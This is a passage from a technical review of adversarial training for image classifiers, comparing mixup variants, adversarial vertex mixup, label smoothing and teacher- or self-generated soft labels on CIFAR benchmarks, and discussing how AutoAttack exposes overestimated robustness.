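| ResNet-18, clean and attacked images | 87.84 | 44.51 | 40.06 |
| ResNet-18, interpolated | 84.60 | 40.83 | 35.13 |
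| Wide ResNet, attacked images only | 87.32 | 49.01 | 46.11 |
| Wide ResNet, clean and attacked images | 89.27 | 48.95 | 44.81 |
| Wide ResNet, interpolated | 87.93 | 50.55 | 43.80 |

On the Wide ResNet, interpolated training was the best of the three methods under PGD and the worst under AutoAttack. On the ResNet-18, it trailed adversarial training on attacked images by nine points. On both networks, training on clean and attacked images without blending, the closest match to the baseline of Lamb and colleagues, had higher accuracy than interpolated training on clean images and under AutoAttack.

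These figures may understate the method's performance. The interpolated networks in *Generalist* had clean accuracy more than five points below what Lamb and colleagues reported, so the settings were probably not the best ones for the method. The follow-up paper, *Generalist++* (2025), gives 42.23% for the Wide ResNet under AutoAttack. It also found that interpolation lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 23.87% to 15.50% on a ResNet-18 and from 25.64% to 18.89% on a Wide ResNet. Against ℓ2 attacks of length 128/255, which none of these networks had trained on, however, the interpolated Wide ResNet had higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the ordinary adversarially trained one (59.66% against 53.97%). The interpolated ResNet-18 had lower accuracy than its ordinary counterpart (51.39% against 56.99%).

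The three comparisons were made by researchers promoting other methods, but in all three the robust accuracy of interpolated training falls further than usual as attacks get stronger. Lamb and colleagues' gain in clean accuracy therefore came with a loss of robustness to stronger attacks.

Their theory doesn't rule this out. They extended the theorem of Zhang, Deng and colleagues to attacked images and proved that the blended loss is approximately at least as large as the loss after a further perturbation. The extension has the same limits as the original theorem and gives no guarantee for test images.

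### Blending before or after the attack

Interpolated training attacks first and blends second, and this order weakens the attack. If δ₁ is the perturbation of the cat image and δ₂ that of the dog image, the blend contains the perturbation

λδ₁ + (1 − λ)δ₂.

If PGD raised a colour value by 8 in the cat image and lowered the same value by 8 in the dog image, blending them with λ = 0.7 changes the value by 5.6 − 2.4 = 3.2. If the signs in the two images are unrelated, about half of the values have opposite changes, and the average size of the change falls from 8 to 5.6. At λ = 0.5, opposite changes cancel completely.

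The perturbation's direction is also poorly suited to the blended image. PGD chose δ₁ to make the cat image look less like a cat and δ₂ to make the dog image look less like a dog, without accounting for how the network responds to the blend, whose label contains both classes. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) makes this objection and argues that the attack should come after mixing, so that it can search for the worst perturbation of the blended image.

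Rebuffi and colleagues compared applying their augmentations before and after the attack, and found that applying them before was significantly better. They give no figures for the difference, and their explanation is about patches, which overwrite parts of the perturbation when applied after the attack.

Attacking the images after mixing them isn't enough to make mixup useful, though. *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) says that Rice and colleagues used this order when they found no gain over early stopping. Weight averaging, along with lighter blends, changed the result for Rebuffi and colleagues.

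Bunk and colleagues tried to strengthen the attack further by giving each of the two images its own perturbation and optimising both perturbations together to maximise the loss on their blend. They argue that this method searches a larger region than perturbing an already blended image.

That argument fails for a fixed λ. If every value in δ₁ and δ₂ is within ±ε, so is every value in λδ₁ + (1 − λ)δ₂, and setting δ₁ = δ₂ can produce any perturbation within that limit. An attack before mixup can therefore produce exactly the same blends as one after it. PGD also moves both perturbations in the same direction at each step, because their gradients differ only by the factors λ and 1 − λ, and PGD uses only the gradient's sign.

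A second idea was to correct the label when the perturbations shift a blend towards one of its two images. But the formula as printed measures the blend's position between the two perturbed images, which λ always determines, so it returns λ unchanged. The remaining difference is that one version of the attack also adjusts λ during its search, which does make new blends available. Bunk and colleagues report consistent gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including under AutoAttack. If those gains hold up, the choice of λ or other training details are more likely causes than the joint perturbation.

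### Adversarial vertex mixup

Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, blended each image with a perturbed version of itself instead of with another image. After PGD finds a perturbation δ for the image x, the method continues in the same direction to a more distant point, the adversarial vertex:

x_v = x + γδ.

With γ = 2, as in their main CIFAR-10 experiments, a colour value can change by up to 16 instead of 8. The network then trains on a random point between the two,

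λx + (1 − λ)x_v,

where every λ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The label changes along the line as well. At the clean image it gives the correct class a probability of 1, and at the vertex a probability of 0.1. With ten classes the vertex label is therefore uniform and contains no information about the class.

For the cat photograph, the ordinary adversarial example x + δ lies halfway along the line. Its label is 0.55 for cat and 0.05 for every other class, whereas standard adversarial training would use 1 for cat. The network learns to become gradually less confident as the perturbation grows, instead of having to stay fully confident up to the edge of the allowed range.

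Lee and colleagues motivate the soft labels with a model of robust overfitting in which one feature identifies the class reliably and many others are only weakly related to it. In a small training set, some of the weak features happen to look as reliable as the strong one. A linear classifier whose score varies as little as possible on the training data then gives the remaining weak features no weight, although a small positive weight would work better on new data. Soft labels are meant to keep training from reducing those weights to zero. The theorems concern the best weights and do not prove that soft labels produce them.

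The main experiment used a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The last column is for PGD on the logit margin instead of the cross-entropy loss.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | Margin PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.88 | 62.68 | 47.69 | 46.34 | 47.35 |
| Adversarial vertex mixup | 93.24 | 78.25 | 62.67 | 58.23 | 53.63 |

On CIFAR-100, the method reportedly raised clean accuracy from 61.29% to 74.81% and robust accuracy, measured under 20 steps of PGD, from 25.17% to 38.49%.

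The method's lead over ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 15 points under ten steps of PGD to 12 under twenty, and to 6 when the attack uses a margin loss. Lee and colleagues noted the drop and warned that the method may not withstand attacks unlike those used in training. They suggested that linear blending teaches the network only the features found on the lines between each image and its adversarial vertex. Adding label smoothing to ordinary adversarial training produced about half of the six-point gain.

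Overfitting in the baseline may explain some of the rest. Their training curves show that ordinary adversarial training started to overfit after 40,000 of the 80,000 steps, while vertex mixup kept improving. If the baseline figures come from the end of training, early stopping would raise them. On the Wide ResNet of Rice and colleagues, overfitting lowered the score by eight points.

The method's most striking results came from combining it with Feature Scatter, a form of adversarial training that perturbs the images in a batch jointly. The combined network kept 82.31% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 81.88% under 100, compared with 69.74% and 67.35% for Feature Scatter alone. But these gains depended heavily on how soft the labels were. Across six levels of softness, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD ranged from 53.4% to 82.3%, while clean accuracy stayed between 91.9% and 93.1%. This suggests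 that the labels were altering how well the attack worked.

Results under AutoAttack give further reason for doubt. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists Feature Scatter's accuracy under AutoAttack as 36.64% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, about 30 points below its accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. The leaderboard has no result for adversarial vertex mixup, but its highest verified figure for any defence is 73.71%, from a much larger network trained on hundreds of millions of extra images. The 82% reported for adversarial vertex mixup in 2020, with a network trained only on CIFAR-10, is therefore almost certainly an overestimate.

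Lee and colleagues checked for gradient masking with transferred attacks. The basic version of vertex mixup had 68.51% accuracy on adversarial examples from an adversarially trained network, compared with 58.23% under white-box PGD. This is evidence against severe masking, but it doesn't guarantee that the white-box attack found every adversarial example.

### Generated images and current leaders

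The largest recent improvements in adversarial training have come with more data. In April 2026, the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench were all from 2023 or 2024, and all used or built on networks trained with 20 million to 300 million synthetic images. The top entry had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the top network had trained on 50 million synthetic images and had 42.66% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists each network's architecture and extra data but not its augmentations, so the ranking doesn't show how many of the top entries used mixup, CutMix or only random crops.

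Experiments that varied both data and augmentation suggest that blending matters less as the amount of data grows. In an earlier version of their work, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) generated new images with a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. The best previous network without outside data had a robust accuracy of 57.14%. CutMix raised this to 60.07%, generated images to 63.58%, and the two together to 64.20%. CutMix therefore added almost three points on its own but only about 0.6 on top of the generated images.

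They attribute the difference to variety. An augmented image stays close to its original photograph, while a generated one can show something the training set lacks. The model that generated the images in this experiment was trained on the same 50,000 photographs, so the images added no outside information.

When extra real photographs were added to the training data, the effect of CutMix depended on the size of the network. Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 images from a larger collection and tested two Wide ResNets at ε = 8/255. CutMix lowered the smaller network's robust accuracy from 63.05% to 62.06% and raised the larger one's from 65.88% to 66.56%. The researchers suggest that the smaller network, with 36 million weights, had no capacity left to learn from altered images, while the larger one, with 267 million, did.

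## Experiments combining smoothed and adaptive labels with adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the image but normally keeps its one-hot label. If PGD has pushed a cat photograph towards "dog", the network is still trained to give "cat" a probability of 1. Several research groups have tried softer labels instead, either smoothing every label by the same amount or adapting the label to each image. In these experiments, most of the robustness comes from the adversarial examples. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* found that smoothed labels can't provide it alone.

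### Why a one-hot label can be wrong for an attacked image

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argued that giving an attacked image its original label is a form of mislabelling. They treat the true label as a list of probabilities. A clear photograph of a cat might have a probability of 1 for "cat", while the attacked version, which looks slightly more like other animals, has only 0.9. If the labels for many such attacked images were drawn from their true probabilities, about 10% would be something other than "cat". Adversarial training labels all of them "cat", so about 10% of the labels are wrong in this sense. Because the attack changes every image in the training set, even small changes can add up to a lot of noise.

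Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the share of wrong labels. Apart from a small term for the size of the sample, it is

(ε/2)(1 − q) · σₘ/L − (ε²/4) · σ_M.

Here q is the average true probability of the assigned class in the original data, L limits how fast the true probabilities can change, and σₘ and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of those probabilities near the images. For small ε, the limit rises with the size of the attack and the ambiguity of the original images. If every original photograph is unambiguous, q is 1 and the theorem guarantees no noise. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so the formula can't be used to calculate how much noise CIFAR-10 contains.

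The experiments are more persuasive. Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, kept the original labels, and trained a Wide ResNet on this fixed set using standard training, without further attacks. The network overfitted badly when the perturbations were 16/255. It did not overfit on the unattacked images, or on images with random Gaussian noise as large as 80/255. The researchers explain that random noise makes a cat harder to see without making it look like a dog.

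Robust overfitting also follows the pattern that label noise would produce. It disappeared when training used small perturbations or only images that other networks classified confidently. Those images are also easier, so the second result doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) corrupted some of the labels and found that test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the wrong ones. Even with no corrupted labels, robust accuracy fell late in training.

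Robust accuracy still counts "cat" as the correct answer for the attacked cat image, so a useful soft label has to give "cat" a higher probability than "dog" or any other class.

### How much uniform smoothing helps

The simplest correction is ordinary label smoothing. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested it as one of many small training choices. They used PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and kept the weights that were most accurate against a ten-step PGD attack.

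| Smoothing factor s | ResNet-18, clean (%) | ResNet-18, PGD (%) | ResNet-18, AutoAttack (%) | Wide ResNet, clean (%) | Wide ResNet, PGD (%) | Wide ResNet, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| 0.1 | 82.69 | 54.04 | 48.76 | 85.96 | 56.88 | 52.74 |
| 0.2 | 82.73 | 54.22 | 49.20 | 86.09 | 57.31 | 53.00 |
| 0.3 | 82.51 | 54.34 | 49.24 | 85.99 | 57.55 | 52.70 |
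| 0.4 | 82.39 | 54.13 | 48.83 | 86.19 | 57.63 | 52.71 |

Moderate smoothing raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 to 0.8 points and left clean accuracy unchanged. Heavier smoothing lost part of that gain, though even s = 0.4 was slightly better than no smoothing. On the Wide ResNet, accuracy under PGD kept rising up to s = 0.4, while accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 0.2. The heavier smoothing seems to have made PGD a little less effective without making the network more robust.

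The small gain is probably not just an effect of gradient masking, because the smoothed networks were also slightly more robust to RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class and no gradients. The improvement was up to 0.4 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.9 on the Wide ResNet. But the benefit was not consistent. On a larger Wide ResNet with a smooth activation function in place of ReLU, accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.64% without smoothing, 53.66% with s = 0.1 and 53.39% with s = 0.2.

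Other settings mattered far more than smoothing. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the first Wide ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%, about seven times the best gain from smoothing. A difference of that size can easily go unnoticed when two published methods are compared, so Pang and colleagues urge researchers to hold these settings fixed.

### When smoothing misleads PGD

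With a weaker form of adversarial training, smoothing can produce a much larger gain that isn't real. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, built a training method to demonstrate this. For each image, it

1. adds random noise of up to η times ε to every colour value,
2. takes one FGSM step and clips the result to within ε of the original, and
3. trains on that image with a smoothed label.

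The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and attacked with 20 steps of PGD. With η = 6 and one-hot labels, robust accuracy was 0%. It rose to about 75% when the correct class's share of the label was lowered to 0.25, and clean accuracy stayed high.

That much robustness would beat the best verified result on RobustBench, and it is hard to see where it could come from. If the FGSM step has size ε, noise six times as large determines about two-thirds of the final colour values regardless of the step's direction, so the network trains mostly on random noise.

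Naseer and colleagues conclude that smoothing had disabled the attack. They suggest that this also explains the high PGD accuracy of Feature Scatter and adversarial vertex mixup, which also use heavily softened labels. When they trained with ten steps of PGD instead of a single step, the effect shrank greatly. This is consistent with the results of Pang and colleagues, who also trained with ten steps and found that smoothing raised accuracy by only about a point, even under PGD.

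### Adversarial labels

Smoothing with a fixed factor gives a clear photograph of a cat and a blurred one the same label, in which "dog" is no more probable than "truck". Adaptive labels can correct either problem, but the earliest well-known version shifted probability in the opposite direction to the one the label-noise argument implies.

Wang and Zhang, in *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019), attacked the label as well as the image. Raising the loss as much as possible means moving probability to classes that the network considers unlikely. Let vₖ = −ln pₖ, which is large when the network gives class k a low probability. The label for each incorrect class is

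yₖ = r/(K − 1) · (vₖ − v_min + γ) / (v̄ − v_min + γ),

where r is the total probability taken from the correct class, v_min and v̄ are the smallest and average v among the incorrect classes, and γ is a small number such as 0.01. The method picks r so that the correct class keeps β times the probability of any other class. If all the incorrect classes are equally likely, the formula reduces to ordinary smoothing.

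Suppose the network gives a cat photograph 0.9 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.00125 for each of the other eight classes. With β = 9, the new label is about 0.53 for cat, 0.059 for each of the other eight classes, and only 0.0001 for dog, the wrong class that the picture most resembles.

Wang and Zhang combined these labels with a one-step attack towards the most likely incorrect class. They also tried uniform smoothing with r = 0.5, so their experiment is one of the few that directly compare uniform and adaptive labels. They tested Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

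| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step training, one-hot labels | 89.9 | 62.6 | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| One-step training, uniform smoothing | 91.1 | 70.6 | 59.2 | 53.3 |
| One-step training, adversarial labels | 90.7 | 69.6 | 59.9 | 55.3 |
| PGD training, one-hot labels | 88.0 | 57.0 | 51.2 | 47.6 |
| PGD training, adversarial labels | 86.8 | 63.4 | 57.8 | 53.2 |

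With one-step adversarial training, uniform label smoothing raised accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack by ten points, and adversarial labels raised it by twelve. On these figures, most of the gain from adversarial labels comes from softening the labels.

Croce and Hein tested two of the bilateral networks with AutoAttack and measured robust accuracies of 29.35% and 26.93%, compared with the reported 58.6% and 66.9%. Both scored below the original network of Mądry and colleagues, which used one-hot labels and kept 44.04%. AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD was no more effective than the original tests, leaving the bilateral networks with 59.09% and 69.62%. The version that maximises a ratio of logit differences, aimed at one wrong class at a time, reduced their accuracy to 33.61% and 29.73%.

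The labels may explain why the cross-entropy attack failed. They lower the highest-scoring incorrect class and raise the others, which evens out the incorrect scores and, as with heavy smoothing, leaves the attack without a clear target. The one-step training may also have contributed, and Croce and Hein did not test the same networks with one-hot labels, so we don't know how much of the fall the labels caused.

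### Smoothing in proportion to the perturbation

*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) varied the amount of smoothing instead of its direction. Its method, customized adversarial training, is based on the idea that some images are naturally close to the decision boundary, and that forcing the network to resist a full-sized attack on them distorts the boundary elsewhere. Each image i therefore has its own limit on attack size, εᵢ, which starts at zero. In each round, the method attacks the image with a limit 0.005 larger than εᵢ. If the attack fails, εᵢ rises by that amount, up to 8/255; otherwise it stays the same.

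The label becomes softer as the limit grows:

(1 − cεᵢ)y + cεᵢ · u,

where c is 10 and u is a random list of class probabilities, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution that treats all classes alike. For a cat photograph that has reached 8/255, the average label is about 0.72 for cat and 0.03 for each other class. If the photograph is stuck at 0.005, the label is about 0.96 for cat. The adaptation carries information about how much perturbation an image can withstand, but none about which classes it resembles.

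On a Wide ResNet, the method reached 93.48% clean accuracy and 73.38% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 87.30% and 52.68% for standard adversarial training. Its accuracy was only 61.88% under a Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the logit margin. Cheng and colleagues raised this to 71.67% by adding a margin term to the training loss. But because training and the attack then both used the margin, the network may have learned to resist that attack in particular.

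Cheng and colleagues checked for gradient masking. Increasing PGD from 10 to 500 steps lowered a VGG-16's accuracy by only about two points, and the Wide ResNet kept 88.66% accuracy on adversarial examples generated from a plain network. Bilateral training had passed similar checks, with 59.3% accuracy against a 1,000-step attack on a margin loss, but AutoAttack later broke two of its networks. Cheng and colleagues report no AutoAttack result, so the gain is unproven.

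In Cheng and colleagues' ablation on a VGG-16, neither the individual limits nor the smoothing improved PGD accuracy much alone, and nearly all of the gain came from using them together. They see this as evidence that each perturbation size needs its own label. The same pattern could also arise if the combination interferes with PGD, as noise and smoothing did in Naseer and colleagues' experiments.

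### Labels from a teacher

A more direct way to correct label noise is to estimate the true probabilities. Dong and colleagues proved, under some assumptions, that an adversarially trained network's own outputs approximate them. Using one network's outputs as labels for another is known as distillation, and the first network is the teacher. Their version trains two networks of the same design:

1. Train the teacher with ordinary adversarial training and one-hot labels.
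2. Attack a set of validation images, and choose a temperature T and a share λ that make the corrected labels fit the true classes of those images best.
3. Train the second network adversarially, giving each attacked image x′ the label λ · p(x′; T) + (1 − λ)y.

The teacher's probabilities p(x′; T) come from dividing its logits by T before the softmax, so a T above 1 makes them more even. Mixing in the one-hot label y corrects cases where the teacher is wrong. Tianlong Chen and colleagues had introduced this kind of self-distillation in 2021 with fixed values, T = 2 and λ = 0.5. The automatic choice for CIFAR-10 was T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8, which gives the teacher more weight but flattens its output less.

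The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 for ResNet-18 networks, using the best weights from each run and the last ones.

| Robust accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, last | CIFAR-100, best | CIFAR-100, last | Tiny-ImageNet, best | Tiny-ImageNet, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 47.35 | 41.42 | 24.79 | 19.75 | 17.20 | 15.40 |
| Teacher, fixed T and λ | 48.76 | 46.33 | 25.77 | 23.58 | 17.86 | 17.18 |
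| Teacher, automatic T and λ | 49.05 | 48.80 | 26.36 | 26.24 | 18.29 | 18.39 |

With the automatic settings, robust overfitting almost vanished. On CIFAR-10, the last weights had more than seven points higher robust accuracy than with one-hot labels. Early stopping achieves most of that improvement more easily, so it is fairer to compare the best weights, where the gain was 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.6 on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. These gains are small, but they hold under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy at the best weights also rose by about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

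### Labels from the network's own average

Training a teacher first roughly doubles the work. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) avoided this in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* by using a running average of the network's own weights as the teacher. This average supplies the labels during training, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues used such an average only for evaluation.

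The average network classifies the clean image x, giving probabilities P(x) after its logits have been divided by a temperature τ. The new label is

λᵢP(x) + (1 − λᵢ)y.

The share λᵢ starts from a common value λ and shrinks when the average network is wrong:

λᵢ = λ − (probability of the predicted class − probability of the correct class),

with negative values set to zero. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the average network gives a cat photograph 0.5 for dog, 0.3 for cat and 0.2 for everything else. Then λᵢ is 0.6, and the label becomes 0.58 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.12 for the rest. The correct class always keeps the highest probability.

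Early in training, the average network has learned little, so τ is high. This makes P(x) almost uniform, and the label is close to ordinary smoothing with a factor of λ. As training continues, τ falls and λ rises, which gives the average network more weight in the label and gradually adds information about the image. The method also uses the new label in the attack, instead of the one-hot label.

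Wu and colleagues tested the labels with both standard adversarial training and TRADES. These are their AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255:

| Robust accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, last | CIFAR-100, best | CIFAR-100, last | Tiny-ImageNet, best | Tiny-ImageNet, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 48.81 | 43.19 | 24.95 | 19.66 | 18.06 | 15.86 |
| With self-generated labels | 50.38 | 47.18 | 26.87 | 24.23 | 19.46 | 18.83 |
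| TRADES | 50.10 | 48.17 | 24.71 | 23.78 | 17.35 | 16.40 |
| With self-generated labels | 51.02 | 50.40 | 26.42 | 25.15 | 19.17 | 18.86 |

The best weights improved in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 1.9 points, which is close to the gain from a separate teacher. There was less overfitting than with one-hot labels in every case except TRADES on CIFAR-100, but with standard adversarial training it was still greater than in the experiments of Dong and colleagues.

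Labels can also change during training without becoming soft. *Dynamic Label Adversarial Training for Deep Learning Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) trains a guide network on clean images alongside the main network, and gives each attacked image a one-hot label for the guide's top class. These labels are often wrong early in training but later approach the originals. In principle, this separates the effect of changing labels from that of softening them, but the method also changes how the attack searches for adversarial examples, so its overall performance doesn't isolate the labels' contribution.

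### Features that classes share

Two recent papers offer different explanations of why soft labels help. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, attribute the benefit to features that several classes share. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels, which help a model distinguish either from a frog, though not from each other. Wheels may also be easier to recognise under attack than features found only on cars.

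One-hot labels penalise the network for using wheels as a feature, because wheels also raise the "truck" score on a picture of a car, which increases the loss. Early in training, when the loss is high, using wheels still reduces it overall. Later, the network can lower the training loss further only by dropping wheels and relying on features specific to cars, even if those generalise less well. A soft label that gives "truck" some probability removes part of the penalty for using wheels.

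To measure how much classes share features, the researchers looked at the network's last layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of features. For every class, they calculated how much each feature contributed to the score on attacked test images and averaged these contributions across the images. They then computed the cosine similarity between the averaged contributions for each pair of classes and added up the positive values. A high total means the classes draw on the same features.

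When a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with one-hot labels, the total for shared features rose from epoch 70 to epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked, and was much lower by the end. With distillation, the total was similar for the best and last weights, and robust accuracy hardly fell. The loss of shared features was also greater with larger perturbations, which cause more robust overfitting.

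This evidence is correlational, so memorising the training images could reduce both robust accuracy and the similarity between classes without one causing the other. Wei and colleagues support the causal explanation with a theorem about a simplified data model, in which shared features are useful for robust classification but more sensitive to the robust loss. Their comparison of checkpoints uses distillation, so it doesn't show whether uniform smoothing preserves shared features equally well.

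### When a robust teacher fails

More robust teachers often aren't better ones, which suggests that a teacher's value doesn't lie only in knowing the true probabilities. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) found that some highly robust teachers left their students with severe robust overfitting. Even when teacher and student had the same design, a teacher saved at its best epoch reduced overfitting, while one saved at its last epoch made it worse.

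They traced the problem to training images that a given network can't learn to classify robustly. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. They used standard adversarial training, TRADES and distillation from four different teachers, with ten random seeds for each of the six methods, and examined each network at the point in training when its robust accuracy was highest.

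| Architecture | Images that all 60 networks misclassified | Images that all 60 classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| Wide ResNet, 34 layers | 1,559 | 16,397 |

The smaller networks failed on far more images, so bad photographs and wrong labels can't be the only causes. A large teacher may have learned a feature that a small student can't represent.

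A short calculation shows why that matters. With two classes, let z be the student's score for the correct class and q the teacher's probability for it. The slope of the training loss is

∂L/∂z = σ(z) − q, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

On an image that the student can't learn, its score z starts near zero and σ(z) near 0.5. If the teacher's probability q is also 0.5, the slope is zero and the image doesn't change the student. If q is 1, the slope is about −0.5 and training keeps raising z. The student has no real feature to use, so it memorises the random noise in that image. Lee and Chung proved for a two-layer network that this memorised noise eventually overwhelms what the student has learned from other images.

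The proof assumes that the student cannot detect the difficult feature at all and that there are very few unlearnable images, their number growing at most with the logarithm of the input's dimension. The ResNet-18 networks had more than 5,000 unlearnable images. The prediction still held on real images, where a teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images strongly indicated how robust its student became. Engineers can therefore use this uncertainty to choose a teacher before training the student.

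### Softness or information

A soft label can lower confidence on every image, lower it further on difficult images, and indicate which other classes an image resembles. Uniform smoothing does only the first. In the two-class calculation, s = 0.1 makes q equal to 0.95 for every image, so the slope on an unlearnable image is still −0.45 and nine-tenths of the pressure to memorise it remains. An uncertain teacher removes that pressure without any information about similar classes, since there is only one alternative class. The explanation by Wei and colleagues, by contrast, depends on labels that reflect similarities between classes, such as a car being more like a truck than a frog.

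The AutoAttack results suggest that informative soft labels improve robustness slightly more than uniform smoothing does. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack at the best weights rose by 0.7 points with uniform smoothing, 1.7 with labels from a separate teacher and 1.6 with self-generated labels. These figures come from three papers with different baselines, and Pang and colleagues showed how much ordinary training settings can affect results. The late-training gains of four to seven points cannot be compared with uniform smoothing, because Pang and colleagues reported only the best weights.

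Wu and colleagues argue against uniform smoothing partly by citing Paleka and Sanyal, who found that uniformly random labelling errors harm robustness more than human annotators' mistakes do. But wrong one-hot labels differ from soft labels. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) compared random one-hot errors with label smoothing in networks trained against three kinds of perturbation at once. The random errors gave some improvement, but smoothing gave more.

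A cleaner test would shuffle the probabilities of the incorrect classes within each of a teacher's labels. Each label would keep its level of confidence but lose the information about which classes are similar. Replacing every label with uniform smoothing of the same average strength would also remove the information about how difficult each image is. The main experiments of Dong and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues include neither control. The direct comparison by Wang and Zhang can't replace these controls, because it relied on PGD and their adaptive labels gave the least probability to the most similar class.

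None of these experiments combined smoothing with mixup or CutMix in adversarial training. The 2022 work on multiple perturbations separately tested smoothing and a method named mixup, but that method averages three perturbations of one image instead of blending two images. Chun and colleagues combined mixup with smoothing, but without adversarial training, and they tested the combination only against FGSM. The benefits may overlap, because mixup already softens labels. By the analysis of Carratino and colleagues, mixup with α = 1 includes smoothing with s = 0.25, which is within the range where the gains for Pang and colleagues levelled off. At α = 0.2, the best setting for Rebuffi and colleagues, the built-in smoothing is only about 0.1, which leaves more room for extra smoothing to help.
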